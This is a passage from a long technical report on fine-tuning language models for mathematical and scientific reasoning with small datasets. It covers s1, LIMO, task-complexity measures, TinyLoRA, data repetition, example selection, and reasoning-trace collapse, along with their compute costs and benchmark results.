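A compute-equivalent gain is not very informative here. Wu measured 13.3% on AIME for the original 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 15.6% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Since s1 scores higher than the larger model, its gain is above 2.2, the ratio of the two models' sizes. Extending the line between those two scores to s1's 50.0% would give a gain of about 400,000, but that figure would be inflated in the same way as Minerva's gain on MATH.

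### Learning from wrong answers

Claude graded only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning rather than the answers. They had added 384 of the 1,000 problems directly, all with solutions graded as correct, and drawn the other 616 at random. If the later grading agreed on the 384, only 152 of the other 616 solutions were correct, or about a quarter.

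A model that mainly learned mathematical content from such data would learn many false results. The improvement on AIME therefore suggests that s1 learned habits such as working in small steps, checking results and trying another approach. This is consistent with elicitation but doesn't prove it, because a trace that ends in a wrong answer can contain many correct steps, and the team did not train a version on correct traces alone.

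Another experiment shows that the traces also taught the model when to stop reasoning. The team cut training texts off at 4,096 tokens, which shortened 74% of the examples, many before the answer. The resulting model reasoned for an average of 20,721 tokens on AIME problems and scored 30.0%. The model trained on complete examples averaged 6,984 tokens and scored 50.0%.

The s1 team discarded every question that Qwen2.5-32B solved, but this doesn't rule out elicitation, because a model that fails a question once might still solve it within 100 attempts. The team also sampled 64 answers per AIME problem from the original Qwen and found that a majority vote among them scored below s1. The share of problems solved at least once in those 64 attempts would have been a better test.

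### The full cost of the traces

The seven H100-hours cover only the final training run. The s1 team used trace length to choose its thousand examples, so it first needed Gemini's traces for all 59,029 questions. The traces averaged 3,600 tokens, about 212 million in total. Google hasn't published Gemini's size, but if Gemini used as many parameters per token as Qwen2.5-32B, writing the traces took 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, three times as many as the fine-tuning. The difficulty filter added two attempts at each of 51,581 questions. If each attempt averaged 1,000 tokens, the filter took nearly as much compute as the fine-tuning.

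Together these steps bring the total to about 0.0006% of Qwen2.5's pretraining compute. This leaves out Claude's grading and, more importantly, the compute used to train Gemini, which is the largest omission. The s1 model also scored below its teacher, Gemini, which got 60.0% on AIME 2024 in the s1 team's test.

LIMO's search probably took far more compute than its training. Every response was under 16,384 tokens, so training for 15 epochs on 800 examples used less than 200 million tokens, or 0.0011% of pretraining. If the 7-billion-parameter filter model made one 500-token attempt at each of ten million problems, it would use about twice the maximum training compute. If 100,000 problems survived, making 32 attempts of 8,000 tokens at each one would take another 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, which is more than 40 times the maximum training compute and about 0.05% of pretraining.

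The filter model for that second step was a Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples. DeepSeek reported that it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, higher than LIMO's 63.3%. Anyone who could repeat LIMO's selection therefore already had a comparable model of the same size.

Longer answers also use more compute. In Wu's tests, the original Qwen2.5-32B rarely wrote more than 1,024 tokens for an AIME problem, while s1 averaged about 7,000. The additional 6,000 tokens take 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations, so after about 12,000 such answers they have used more compute than the fine-tuning. Budget forcing adds few tokens, since the run that scored 57% averaged 7,320.

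### Thirty questions and a public exam

If a model's true success rate is 50%, chance typically moves its score on a 30-question exam by about nine points in either direction. Budget forcing gained s1 two problems, or about seven points, which is within that range. The gain from fine-tuning is easier to trust because the score on MATH-500, which has far more questions, also rose, by 8.6 points.

Scores also depend on the testing procedure. Muennighoff and colleagues found that they could change between runs even with identical settings and no deliberate randomness. Tiny numerical differences, caused for instance by processing a different number of questions at once, could change one token and then the rest of a long trace. For the original Qwen2.5-32B, the s1 team measured 26.7% on AIME 2024, the LIMO team 16.5% and Wu 13.3%. With Wu's baseline, s1's gain would be 37 percentage points instead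 of 23. Because the baselines differ this much, s1's gain can't safely be compared directly with LIMO's.

Qwen2.5's pretraining data may also be contaminated with test questions and solutions. The 2024 exam took place months before Alibaba released the model in September of that year, and MATH has been public since 2021. Both teams removed training examples that shared sequences of words with the tests, but this couldn't remove anything from Qwen's pretraining data. Leaked questions would also raise the original model's score, so contamination doesn't necessarily inflate the gain from fine-tuning. It could inflate the gain if longer reasoning helps a model recall a solution it has partly memorised.

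The 2025 exam is a cleaner test because it took place after Qwen2.5's release. A later appendix to the s1 paper compares several models on both exams, all without budget forcing. One of them is s1.1, which the team trained on the same 1,000 questions with new traces from DeepSeek R1.

| Model | Examples for reasoning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 50.0% |
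| LIMO, first version | 817 | 56.3% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 58.3% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | well over 800,000 | 79.8% | 70.0% |

Every model scored lower on the 2025 exam, but s1 fell the furthest, from 15 problems to eight. That could mean Qwen had seen the 2024 questions. However, s1.1 started from the same Qwen model and lost only two problems. Memorised questions can't explain its 50.0% on an exam that didn't exist when Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. Its score is therefore better evidence than s1's that a thousand traces can produce a strong mathematical reasoner. It also shows how much the teacher matters, since the questions and training procedure stayed the same.

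### When more examples help

In the main s1 paper's comparison table, Bespoke-32B, trained on 17,000 examples from R1, scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on 800,000, scored 72.6%. The s1.1 model, also trained on examples from R1, scored 56.7% with 1,000. In this rough comparison, 800 times as many examples added about 16 points.

Even that modest gain is uncertain. In the later appendix, the model trained on 800,000 examples scores only 58.3% on AIME 2024, while Wu measured 77.8%. The model did no better than s1.1 on AIME 2025. The s1 paper's other tests also show little benefit from the larger sets. On MATH-500, s1.1 scored 94.4% and the 800,000-example model scored 94.3%. One reason may be that only 600,000 of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were reasoning examples, according to reports cited by Bespoke Labs.

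The case for larger datasets is stronger for smaller models and a wider range of tasks. *OpenThoughts*, a project to build public training data for reasoning models, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to choose questions and generate answers. It then scaled up the best method to 1.2 million examples, with Alibaba's QwQ-32B as the teacher. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 51% on LiveCodeBench, a test of competition programming, and 53% on AIME 2025, 15 points above DeepSeek's earlier R1-distilled model of the same size.

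OpenThinker3-7B did slightly better on AIME 2025 than s1.1, which has more than four times as many parameters. If its training examples average 10,000 tokens, one pass over them processes 12 billion tokens, about 500 times as many as the whole s1 run. That would still be only 0.07% of an 18-trillion-token pretraining run. If the model will answer millions of questions, the compute saved in answering them could soon exceed the extra compute used in training, because a 7-billion-parameter model needs less than a quarter of the compute per token of a 32-billion-parameter one.

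## What a small dataset adds to a model (2026)

The s1 and LIMO teams both believed that their examples had activated an ability Qwen2.5 already had, but neither measured how much information the examples had added. Several groups tried to do so in 2026. One counted the bits needed to adapt a model to a task, and another trained only 13 parameters. Others compared new examples with repeated ones, or looked for ways to choose examples using less compute. For mathematics, most of their results suggest that fine-tuning elicits an existing ability rather than teaching a new one, although none of the experiments fully separates the two.

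### The shortest program that reaches a score

LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis sets no limit on how much training counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed to measure the amount in bits. They define a task T by its possible inputs, the probability of each input and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length of the shortest program P whose average score is at least δ:

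C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems from scratch would have to contain a good deal of English as well as arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. It could be much shorter if it could use a language model. The conditional complexity, C(T, δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can read the model's weights θ, which don't count toward its length. C(T, δ) minus C(T, δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task.

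In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks with high complexity have low conditional complexity given a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a cut-off for "low", so they plot the best score against program length.

No algorithm can compute these complexities in general, so researchers can only look for programs that work and use the length of each as an upper bound. The team wrote its programs in Python and counted the script and the files it loads, but not software libraries.

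A training set becomes a program that stores compressed examples, unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and answers the test questions. The model compresses the examples, using as many bits for each token as its loss on that token, so text it already predicts well takes almost no space. An adapter is a small set of extra weights for a model whose original weights stay fixed. It becomes a program that stores the extra weights at 16 bits each or fewer. The usual kind is LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's large ones. A prompt becomes a program that stores the compressed prompt and places it before every question.

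### From 545 bytes to 6 gigabytes

The team used base models whose training data is public, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion). The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys rules such as using only lowercase letters.

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The script for a prompting method takes 3,704 bits on its own, so the compressed prompt was probably about 80 bytes long. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph in the ImageNet collection, reached 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better. In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo 3's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. All three models reached their best IFEval scores with programs slightly longer than 1.25 megabytes.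 By comparison, the pretraining data of Olmo 3 7B fills about 24 terabytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared stages of training. When Olmo 3 7B had random weights, no program they tried scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, its best program scored 67.6% and was about 625 kilobytes long. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best score, 58.4%, only with a 6.2-gigabyte program. After post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, SmolLM3's best score rose to 82.8%. For both post-trained models, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the score.

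The team concludes that pretraining makes high scores possible and that post-training makes them easy to reach. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because both models' developers had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which had therefore already done much of the adapting that the programs were supposed to do.

The reported length of 6.2 gigabytes is also more than SmolLM3 needs, because it counts the whole fine-tuned model with every weight stored at 16 bits. A program could instead store the training examples and repeat the fine-tuning run. By the team's figures, the GSM8K training set compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits for this model, or roughly 4 megabytes. If the run can be repeated exactly, the required length is at most about 1/1,700 of the reported one.

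### What the measure settles

Defenders of the hypothesis had argued that fine-tuning needs few examples, that it can work by changing few parameters, and that a prompt can sometimes replace it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat all of these as ways to find a short program, so the evidence can be compared by program length. Earlier work had compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter and presented this as very little, which is a weak argument by this measure. For a 3-billion-parameter model, one bit per parameter is 3 billion bits, or 100 times the size of the compressed GSM8K training set.

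Critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues objected that accuracy keeps rising as the number of examples grows. The new definition allows for this because complexity depends on the target score. A few hundred bytes may be enough to reach 72%, while reaching 95% could take far more. Another critique, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), counts as superficial only what a model can do after training changes its output layer, and finds that reasoning takes more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that training the output layer of Olmo 3 7B gives neither a short program nor a high score on GSM8K. Output-layer training is therefore a poor test of how little information the task requires.

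This answers both critiques well, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute because, without a cut-off for length or score, a bad result on one task only changes one point on a curve.

These program lengths are upper bounds, so shorter programs may exist. The 72.2% from 545 bytes would still stand, but the finding that pretrained models need megabytes for their best scores could change if someone found a shorter program. The researchers tried to shorten theirs by combining stored examples with a few trained weights, which brought no improvement. They say it is unclear whether their programs are near the limit or the method was poor. They also have no estimate of a task's complexity without a model, so they haven't measured how much information a model contains about the task.

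Program length also doesn't measure compute. The rules of chess fit in a few kilobytes, and a short program could use them to practise against itself for weeks, learning nearly everything during the run. A program that stores examples and then fine-tunes on them could also do learning that its length doesn't reflect. Stored adapter weights are better evidence, because the training is finished before the program starts.

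### Thirteen trained parameters

On a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter has about 3 million. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which can have as few as one. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a factorisation of W and describe its main directions. The researchers keep two of these directions. Each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many weight matrices can share.

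The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, using either SFT or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote four answers to each problem and received a reward for each correct one.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K after reinforcement learning | GSM8K after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take 26 bytes, about as much as a five-word phrase. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs more capacity because the model has to learn every token of a demonstration, including wording irrelevant to solving the problem. In reinforcement learning, the only useful outside information is whether each answer was right, at most one bit per answer. Three passes through the problems therefore provide at most 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes.

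The gain on GSM8K may be smaller than it looks. The same paper lists 88.2% for the untrained model under a different training and testing setup, where training 13 parameters raised the score only to 91.8%. Much of the jump from 76% could therefore come from the form of the answers. The harder tests give better evidence. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion, so training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the full gain.

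Twenty-six bytes can't hold a method for solving competition problems, so the method must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the training mainly changed the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same score, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. All the tests were in mathematics, and the researchers don't claim the result holds for other subjects.

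An update this small leaves little room for memorising the training answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore uses TinyLoRA to derive mathematical guarantees about performance on new problems. But freezing the other weights saves at most about a third of the arithmetic, because every training step still runs the whole model forwards and backwards.

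### Many passes over few examples

The s1 team trained for 5 epochs and the LIMO team for 15, but neither studied the effect of repetition. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) isolated that effect in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* by fixing the number of updates. With 51,200 updates of one example each, a model could be trained on 51,200 examples once or 400 examples 128 times, for about the same compute. The examples were reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens on mathematics, code and other subjects. A full run therefore processed at most 512 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the 5.93 trillion in Olmo 3 7B's main pretraining stage.

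The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. The last column gives the share of training tokens that Olmo 3 ranked first after the run.

| Examples | Epochs | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Training tokens predicted (Olmo 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
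| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

The team chose each model's learning rate by testing on one epoch of 51,200 examples, so the comparison, if anything, favours the large dataset. Repetition still more than doubled the scores. In pretraining, by contrast, repeated text usually soon loses most of its value.

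Kopiczko and colleagues recommend stopping training when the model predicts nearly every training token correctly. The loss on unseen traces doesn't show when to stop, since it rose while the scores improved, much as it did in LIMA's training. Training past that point did not hurt Olmo 3, but Qwen3 4B's score fell to less than half of its best.

Much of the improvement came from learning to finish answers within the 30,000-token limit. Olmo 3 completed 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32. Unfinished answers count as wrong, which explains how the model trained on 51,200 examples scored 11.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25%. Dividing accuracy by the share of completed answers suggests that the one-epoch model was right in about 70% of the answers it completed and the 32-epoch model in about 44%, although the first group probably contained easier questions. The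 experiment may therefore show more about how many repetitions a model needs to learn the form of a complete answer than about the value of new examples for reasoning.

New examples helped when they came from a good teacher model. With traces from Qwen3 8B, going from 400 to 1,600 examples at 16 epochs raised Olmo 3's average from 26.1% to 35.5%. With traces from Qwen3 0.6B, the same increase raised it only from 20.6% to 20.8%.

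The team also compared correct and incorrect traces, which the s1 team had mixed in one dataset. A model trained on 400 traces with wrong final answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% for one trained on 400 traces with right answers. This is strong evidence that the model learned something other than the answers. It doesn't show that errors are useful, because the wrong traces may have come from harder problems.

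### Choosing the examples

Choosing s1's thousand examples took more compute than training on them, mainly because the team first needed a complete trace for every candidate. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, found that the opening of a trace contains much of the information needed for the choice. Their method has two steps:

1. Add random noise to the model's weights and measure the loss on the first 100 tokens of each trace, where the writer usually restates the problem. Hard problems tend to give a higher loss, so the method discards the group with the lower loss.
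2. Measure the loss on the first 1,000 tokens with several altered versions of the model, made by moving its weights in the direction that fine-tuning would take them. Traces with similar losses across these versions tend to change the model in similar ways. The method sorts the traces into groups on this basis and takes a few from each, preferring those whose loss rises most.

The researchers selected 1,000 examples from 23,493 medical questions and tested the fine-tuned models on ten medical benchmarks. Their method beat the next best by 1.1 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 1.7 on Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model scored 57.7% with the full method and 54.1% with all of the method's components removed. On a mathematics dataset with much longer traces, the method processed 91% fewer tokens than methods that read each trace in full.

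The second step needs a model that has already been fine-tuned, and the token count leaves out the compute used to train it. In the main medical experiment, the researchers trained this model on all 23,493 examples, which takes about 23 times as much compute as the final run on 1,000. Shorter preliminary runs also gave reasonable results, but a badly undertrained model made the selection worse. The method therefore saves the most compute for a developer who already has a suitable fine-tuned model.

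The best choice of training data also depends on the student model. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) had two larger models answer 12,000 problems from MATH. They trained each student on either the answers to which it had initially assigned the highest probability or those to which it had assigned the lowest. After one epoch, the likely answers gave better results on nearly all of ten tests, but after five epochs the larger students did better with the unlikely ones.

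| Student | Tests where likely answers were better | Tests where unlikely answers were better | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4B | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 7B | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 8B | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Unlikely answers take more bits to store in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs, so they contain more that is new to the student. Dang and colleagues found that the smallest models couldn't learn this material and often repeated themselves. Size may not be the cause, because the 7B student was a mathematics specialist and the 4B and 8B students came from a newer generation of Qwen than the others. The advantage for the 8B student was often tiny, such as 93.0% against 92.0% on MATH, and each score is the best of 20 saved versions of the model.

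### Elicitation against teaching

Elicitation best explains why a very short prompt or 13 parameters can raise mathematics scores so much. It also explains why incorrect traces work as well as correct ones. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites a more extreme case in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues also lean towards elicitation but call the cause of the repetition effect an open problem.

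Other results are easier to explain if fine-tuning teaches the model new skills. Olmo 3 kept improving with more traces from a strong teacher, but not with more from a weak one. If the traces only showed the model how to lay out an answer, the teacher's ability should matter less. Yu and colleagues also cite studies in which SFT increased the number of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts, and one in which models combined simple learned skills to solve harder problems.

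Even a small dataset can hold a lot of new content. If the 4.7 million tokens in s1's training set compress to half a bit each, they hold about 290 kilobytes, enough for thousands of facts. We therefore can't tell from a dataset's size whether a model learned new content or drew on what it already had. The 13-parameter result is more informative because the update is too small to contain much. But it came from reinforcement learning, so it shows what Qwen2.5 already had without proving that SFT on a thousand traces adds nothing more.

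The Interconnects newsletter article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* generally takes the elicitation view of post-training but rejects LIMA's hypothesis. It argues that later training can change how a model reasons, not just its style. It also points out that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and that it is safer to assume the model encountered the skill in pretraining.

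To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need material that the base model can't have seen. This is simple for facts, because a researcher could invent 1,000 people and assign each of them one of 1,024 birthplaces at random. Each birthplace takes 10 bits, so 13 parameters at 16 bits each could store only about 20 of them. Teaching all 1,000 would take at least 625 parameters, however good the training method. Raghavendra and colleagues' test with 100 recent news events showed that fine-tuning can add facts, but it had no matching set of familiar facts to show how much less training those would need.

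Skills are harder to test. A researcher could invent a game or a mathematical notation, write problems in it and pair them with familiar problems of similar length and difficulty. The researcher would then train one copy of the base model on traces for the invented problems and another on traces for the familiar ones, varying the number of examples and trained parameters in the same way for both. The base model would also attempt each problem many times, with a prompt that explains the answer format. If the invented problems needed far more examples and parameters to reach the same score, the familiar ones must have drawn on something from pretraining. If both improved equally fast, the traces probably brought out general habits, such as checking each step.

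Olmo 3 would suit such an experiment because researchers can search its pretraining data for anything resembling the invented material. Yu and colleagues call for more controlled studies of this kind, since many conclusions about reasoning data still rest on correlations. The answer would probably be a matter of degree, because even an invented game relies on counting and logic, which appear many times in a base model's pretraining data.

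## Specialising current models: gains, losses, budgets and rules (2025 to 2026)

Small datasets work well for mathematics because base models have already seen so much of it. In controlled experiments in 2026 with theoretical physics, chemistry and programming, scores in the trained subject often rose, but some models got worse at things that were not in the training data. At least one company that sells a specialist model used several times as much compute on further training as it took to train the base model. At that scale, European rules may treat the company as the provider of a new model.

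### Quantum field theory from a thousand problems

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same problems in quantum field theory, the branch of physics that describes particles as disturbances in fields. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces.

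Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the problems and solutions, and the team kept the problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 could also solve. A model answers by writing a Python function, and a program compares the function's outputs with those of the reference solution, usually on five inputs. The main experiments used about 1,000 easy problems for training and 80 for testing.

For SFT, the larger model Qwen3-30B-A3B made five attempts at each training problem, and the small model trained for five epochs on the correct attempts. For reinforcement learning, the small model wrote 32 answers each time it was given a problem and received a reward for each correct one. The table gives the average score over 100 attempts per problem.

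| Test | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy synthetic problems | 39.4% | 58.4% | 54.1% |
| Medium synthetic problems | 26.7% | 45.4% | 43.2% |
| Hard synthetic problems | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Adapted from textbooks and courses | 8.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |
| Adapted from physics papers | 19.1% | 19.5% | 25.0% |
| TPBench | 25.7% | 29.0% | 31.4% |

SFT did better on problems like those in the training set, while reinforcement learning did better on problems written by people. Reinforcement learning's gains are unlikely to come from the base model having seen the problems in pretraining. The textbook problems and papers are public, but TPBench is private, and reinforcement learning gained almost the same there (5.7 points) as on the textbook problems (5.6) and the papers (5.9). SFT's lead on the easy problems is less certain, since it is 4.3 points on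 80 problems with one main training run per method.

Some of the gain came from more consistently solving problems that the model could already sometimes solve. On TPBench, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved at least once in five attempts by only 0.8 points, from 40.3% to 41.1%. On the textbook problems, that share rose by 8.4 points, more than the single-attempt score did, so the model started to solve some that it had rarely or never solved before, although five attempts are too few to show which.

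The team had another model classify the mistakes in wrong answers. On ten problems where both methods had helped a lot, wrong answers averaged 0.55 factual errors before training, 0.28 after reinforcement learning and 0.32 after SFT. Mathematical errors per wrong answer rose from 0.50 to 0.64 after reinforcement learning and 0.60 after SFT. The drop in factual errors is surprising for reinforcement learning, because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. The correct physics must have come from the model itself or from the wording of the problems, which suggests elicitation. But the "factual" category also includes misread questions, so better reading could account for part of the drop.

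The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. Traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weakest of three teachers on these problems, gave the best result on the easy test, at 58.4%, compared with 50.4% for gpt-oss-120B and 47.3% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Woodward and colleagues suspect that the weakest teacher's style was closest to the student's.

Fine-tuning still used a tiny share of pretraining compute. The reinforcement learning run produced about 280,000 answers of roughly 7,100 tokens each, or 2 billion tokens. Generating these and training on them takes about 0.015% of the compute for Qwen2.5's 18-trillion-token pretraining. SFT's share was under 0.006%, since all the team's released traces total about 200 million tokens. Preparing the easy problems cost around $700, going by the team's cost per problem. An SFT run took at most 20 chip-hours, or $80 at $4 per chip-hour.

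Some test problems came with notes on conventions that gave away much of the solution, and the reinforcement-learning score fell from about 60% to 54% when the team corrected them. The team also struggled to get any improvement from reinforcement learning on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. They suggest that the model was too small and already too heavily optimised to specialise further.

### Training on code alone

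Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, trained six general instruction-following models on only Python problems and solutions. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers sorted 35,974 examples into ten categories by how the solution works, such as dynamic programming or text parsing. They then trained a LoRA adapter for each model on 1,706 examples drawn evenly from the ten categories.

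The researchers tested each model before and after training on three code tests, three mathematics tests and five sets of questions about science, finance, law and medicine. Average scores on the questions rose for all six models, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Average mathematics scores rose for four models, and average code scores rose for only three. Qwen3-4B gained 1.4 points in mathematics but lost 6.5 in code, which it was trained on. Gemma 2 gained 0.5 in code and lost 3.0 in mathematics, and Llama 3.2 scored lower in both.

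Oddly, training on code helped with science questions more dependably than with code. The team also trained each model on each category separately, and the average score on the questions rose in all 60 cases. Since the gain hardly depended on the content of the examples, it probably came from something they share, such as a direct answer in a fixed form. In a check with one run per case, leaving out the two science tests reduced the number of gains from 60 to 45, so much of the benefit was in those tests. As for the losses in code, Alibaba had probably trained Qwen3 on far more and better code than these 1,706 examples, so they could do little except disturb what it had learned.

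No category of examples was best for every model. On medium-difficulty MATH problems, examples of routine implementation raised Llama 3.1's score by 7.6 points, while examples of dynamic programming lowered it by 2.9. For Llama 3.2, routine implementation lowered the score by 1.9 points and dynamic programming raised it by 1.9.

Yu and colleagues also looked for mixtures of two or three categories that beat both their best single category and the full set of examples. They found 27 such mixtures in 198 comparisons, using 10 to 14% of the data. If the scores had been in random order, about ten would have qualified. The result is suggestive, but they had used the same tests to pick the categories, and a developer couldn't have known in advance which mixtures would succeed.

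### Better chemistry answers without the reasoning

A reasoning model writes its reasoning trace between two markers and then gives its answer. Most companies' fine-tuning datasets contain questions and answers but no reasoning traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models on such data. Their dataset had 2,674 chemistry questions, each with a short explanation and an answer. They trained LoRA adapters for three epochs and tested the models throughout training on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and a set of Python problems.

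They used these measures:

- The valid reasoning rate is the share of responses with a complete, non-empty trace.
- Three further rates divide the remaining responses into those with an empty trace, no trace, or a truncated one that the model started but never closed.
- Reasoning-conditioned accuracy is the score on only those responses that have a valid trace.

None of these measures shows whether the reasoning is correct or whether the model used it to reach the answer.

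Training raised Qwen3-8B's chemistry score from 28.9% to 54.1%, but its valid reasoning rate fell from 73% to zero, a loss not visible in the score. The reasoning traces had disappeared by step 700 of 2,000.

Part of that success came from the model finishing more of its responses. Before the training, 27% of the chemistry responses broke off inside the trace, before giving an answer. The model answered 39.6% of the rest correctly. If the unfinished questions were no harder than the others, finishing them would account for 11 of the 25 points gained. Much of the improvement in Kopiczko and colleagues' repetition experiment also came from the model completing more of its answers.

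### Forgetting mathematics

The chemistry training also lowered some scores in mathematics and code, which it did not cover. The table shows results with each model's default format for examples without reasoning.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Valid reasoning on GSM8K after | Python before | Python after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.3% | 79.5% | 60.2% | 65.6% | 67.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 96.5% | 41.4% | 44.9% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
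| Llama-R1-8B | 85.9% | 69.9% | 58.6% | 66.8% | 58.4% |
| Nemotron-7B | 94.5% | 92.4% | 99.4% | 67.6% | 66.4% |

With 256 questions per test, differences of a few points could be chance, but the three large drops on GSM8K could not.

Olmo's score fell by more than half, mainly because 55% of its responses stopped before closing the trace and gave no answer. Almost all of these ended well short of the length limit. When Olmo completed a trace, it was still right 92% of the time, so its arithmetic had not become much worse.

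The figures for Qwen3-8B support the same conclusion. After training, 60.2% of its GSM8K responses had a valid trace, 21.7% had an empty one and 18.2% had a truncated one. If all the truncated responses counted as wrong, about 93% of the responses with an empty trace must have been correct. Skipping the trace therefore did little harm on these easy problems, and truncation caused nearly all of the loss in accuracy.

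Llama-R1-8B did lose some mathematical ability. Even when it produced a valid trace, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 76.0%. Other training formats restored its traces on every GSM8K question, but its score stayed around 70%.

### What kept the reasoning intact

If a training example contains an empty trace, the model lowers its loss by learning to leave the trace empty. Twist and colleagues tried leaving the empty trace's tokens out of the loss (loss masking). In a second version they masked the question too, so that only the response counted towards the loss. They also tried distillation, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini writing a short line of reasoning for each training example. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

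| Training format | Chemistry score | Chemistry, valid reasoning | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 73.0% | 95.3% |
| Empty trace (default) | 54.1% | 0% | 79.5% |
| No trace or markers | 52.3% | 0% | 96.3% |
| Empty trace, masked | 42.8% | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| Empty trace and question masked | 45.1% | 83.0% | 96.5% |
| Traces from GPT-5-mini | 50.8% | 99.2% | 96.7% |

Masking takes no extra data and almost no extra compute, but it lost around ten points in chemistry. Distillation kept nearly all of the gain and also preserved the reasoning. Leaving out the markers prevented the loss on GSM8K, which would have been enough for a developer who cared only about scores.

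The same choices had different effects on other models. Leaving out the markers was the worse option for Olmo and Llama-R1. Distillation, the best method for Qwen3-8B, reduced Olmo's GSM8K score to 21.1%. Olmo did better with an empty trace and less training. When its chemistry score peaked at 32.0%, it still scored 87.9% on GSM8K.

The s1 and LIMO teams avoided this problem because their examples contained full traces. A model quickly picks up the form of its examples, so a small dataset can harm it considerably as well as help it. Testing the model only on the subject it was trained on would miss the harm.

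### Post-training budgets

All of these experiments used a tiny share of pretraining compute. At 1,000 tokens per example, Yu and colleagues' main runs processed about 1.7 million tokens, or 0.00001% of the tokens used to pretrain Qwen2.5. Commercial developers have used a larger share.

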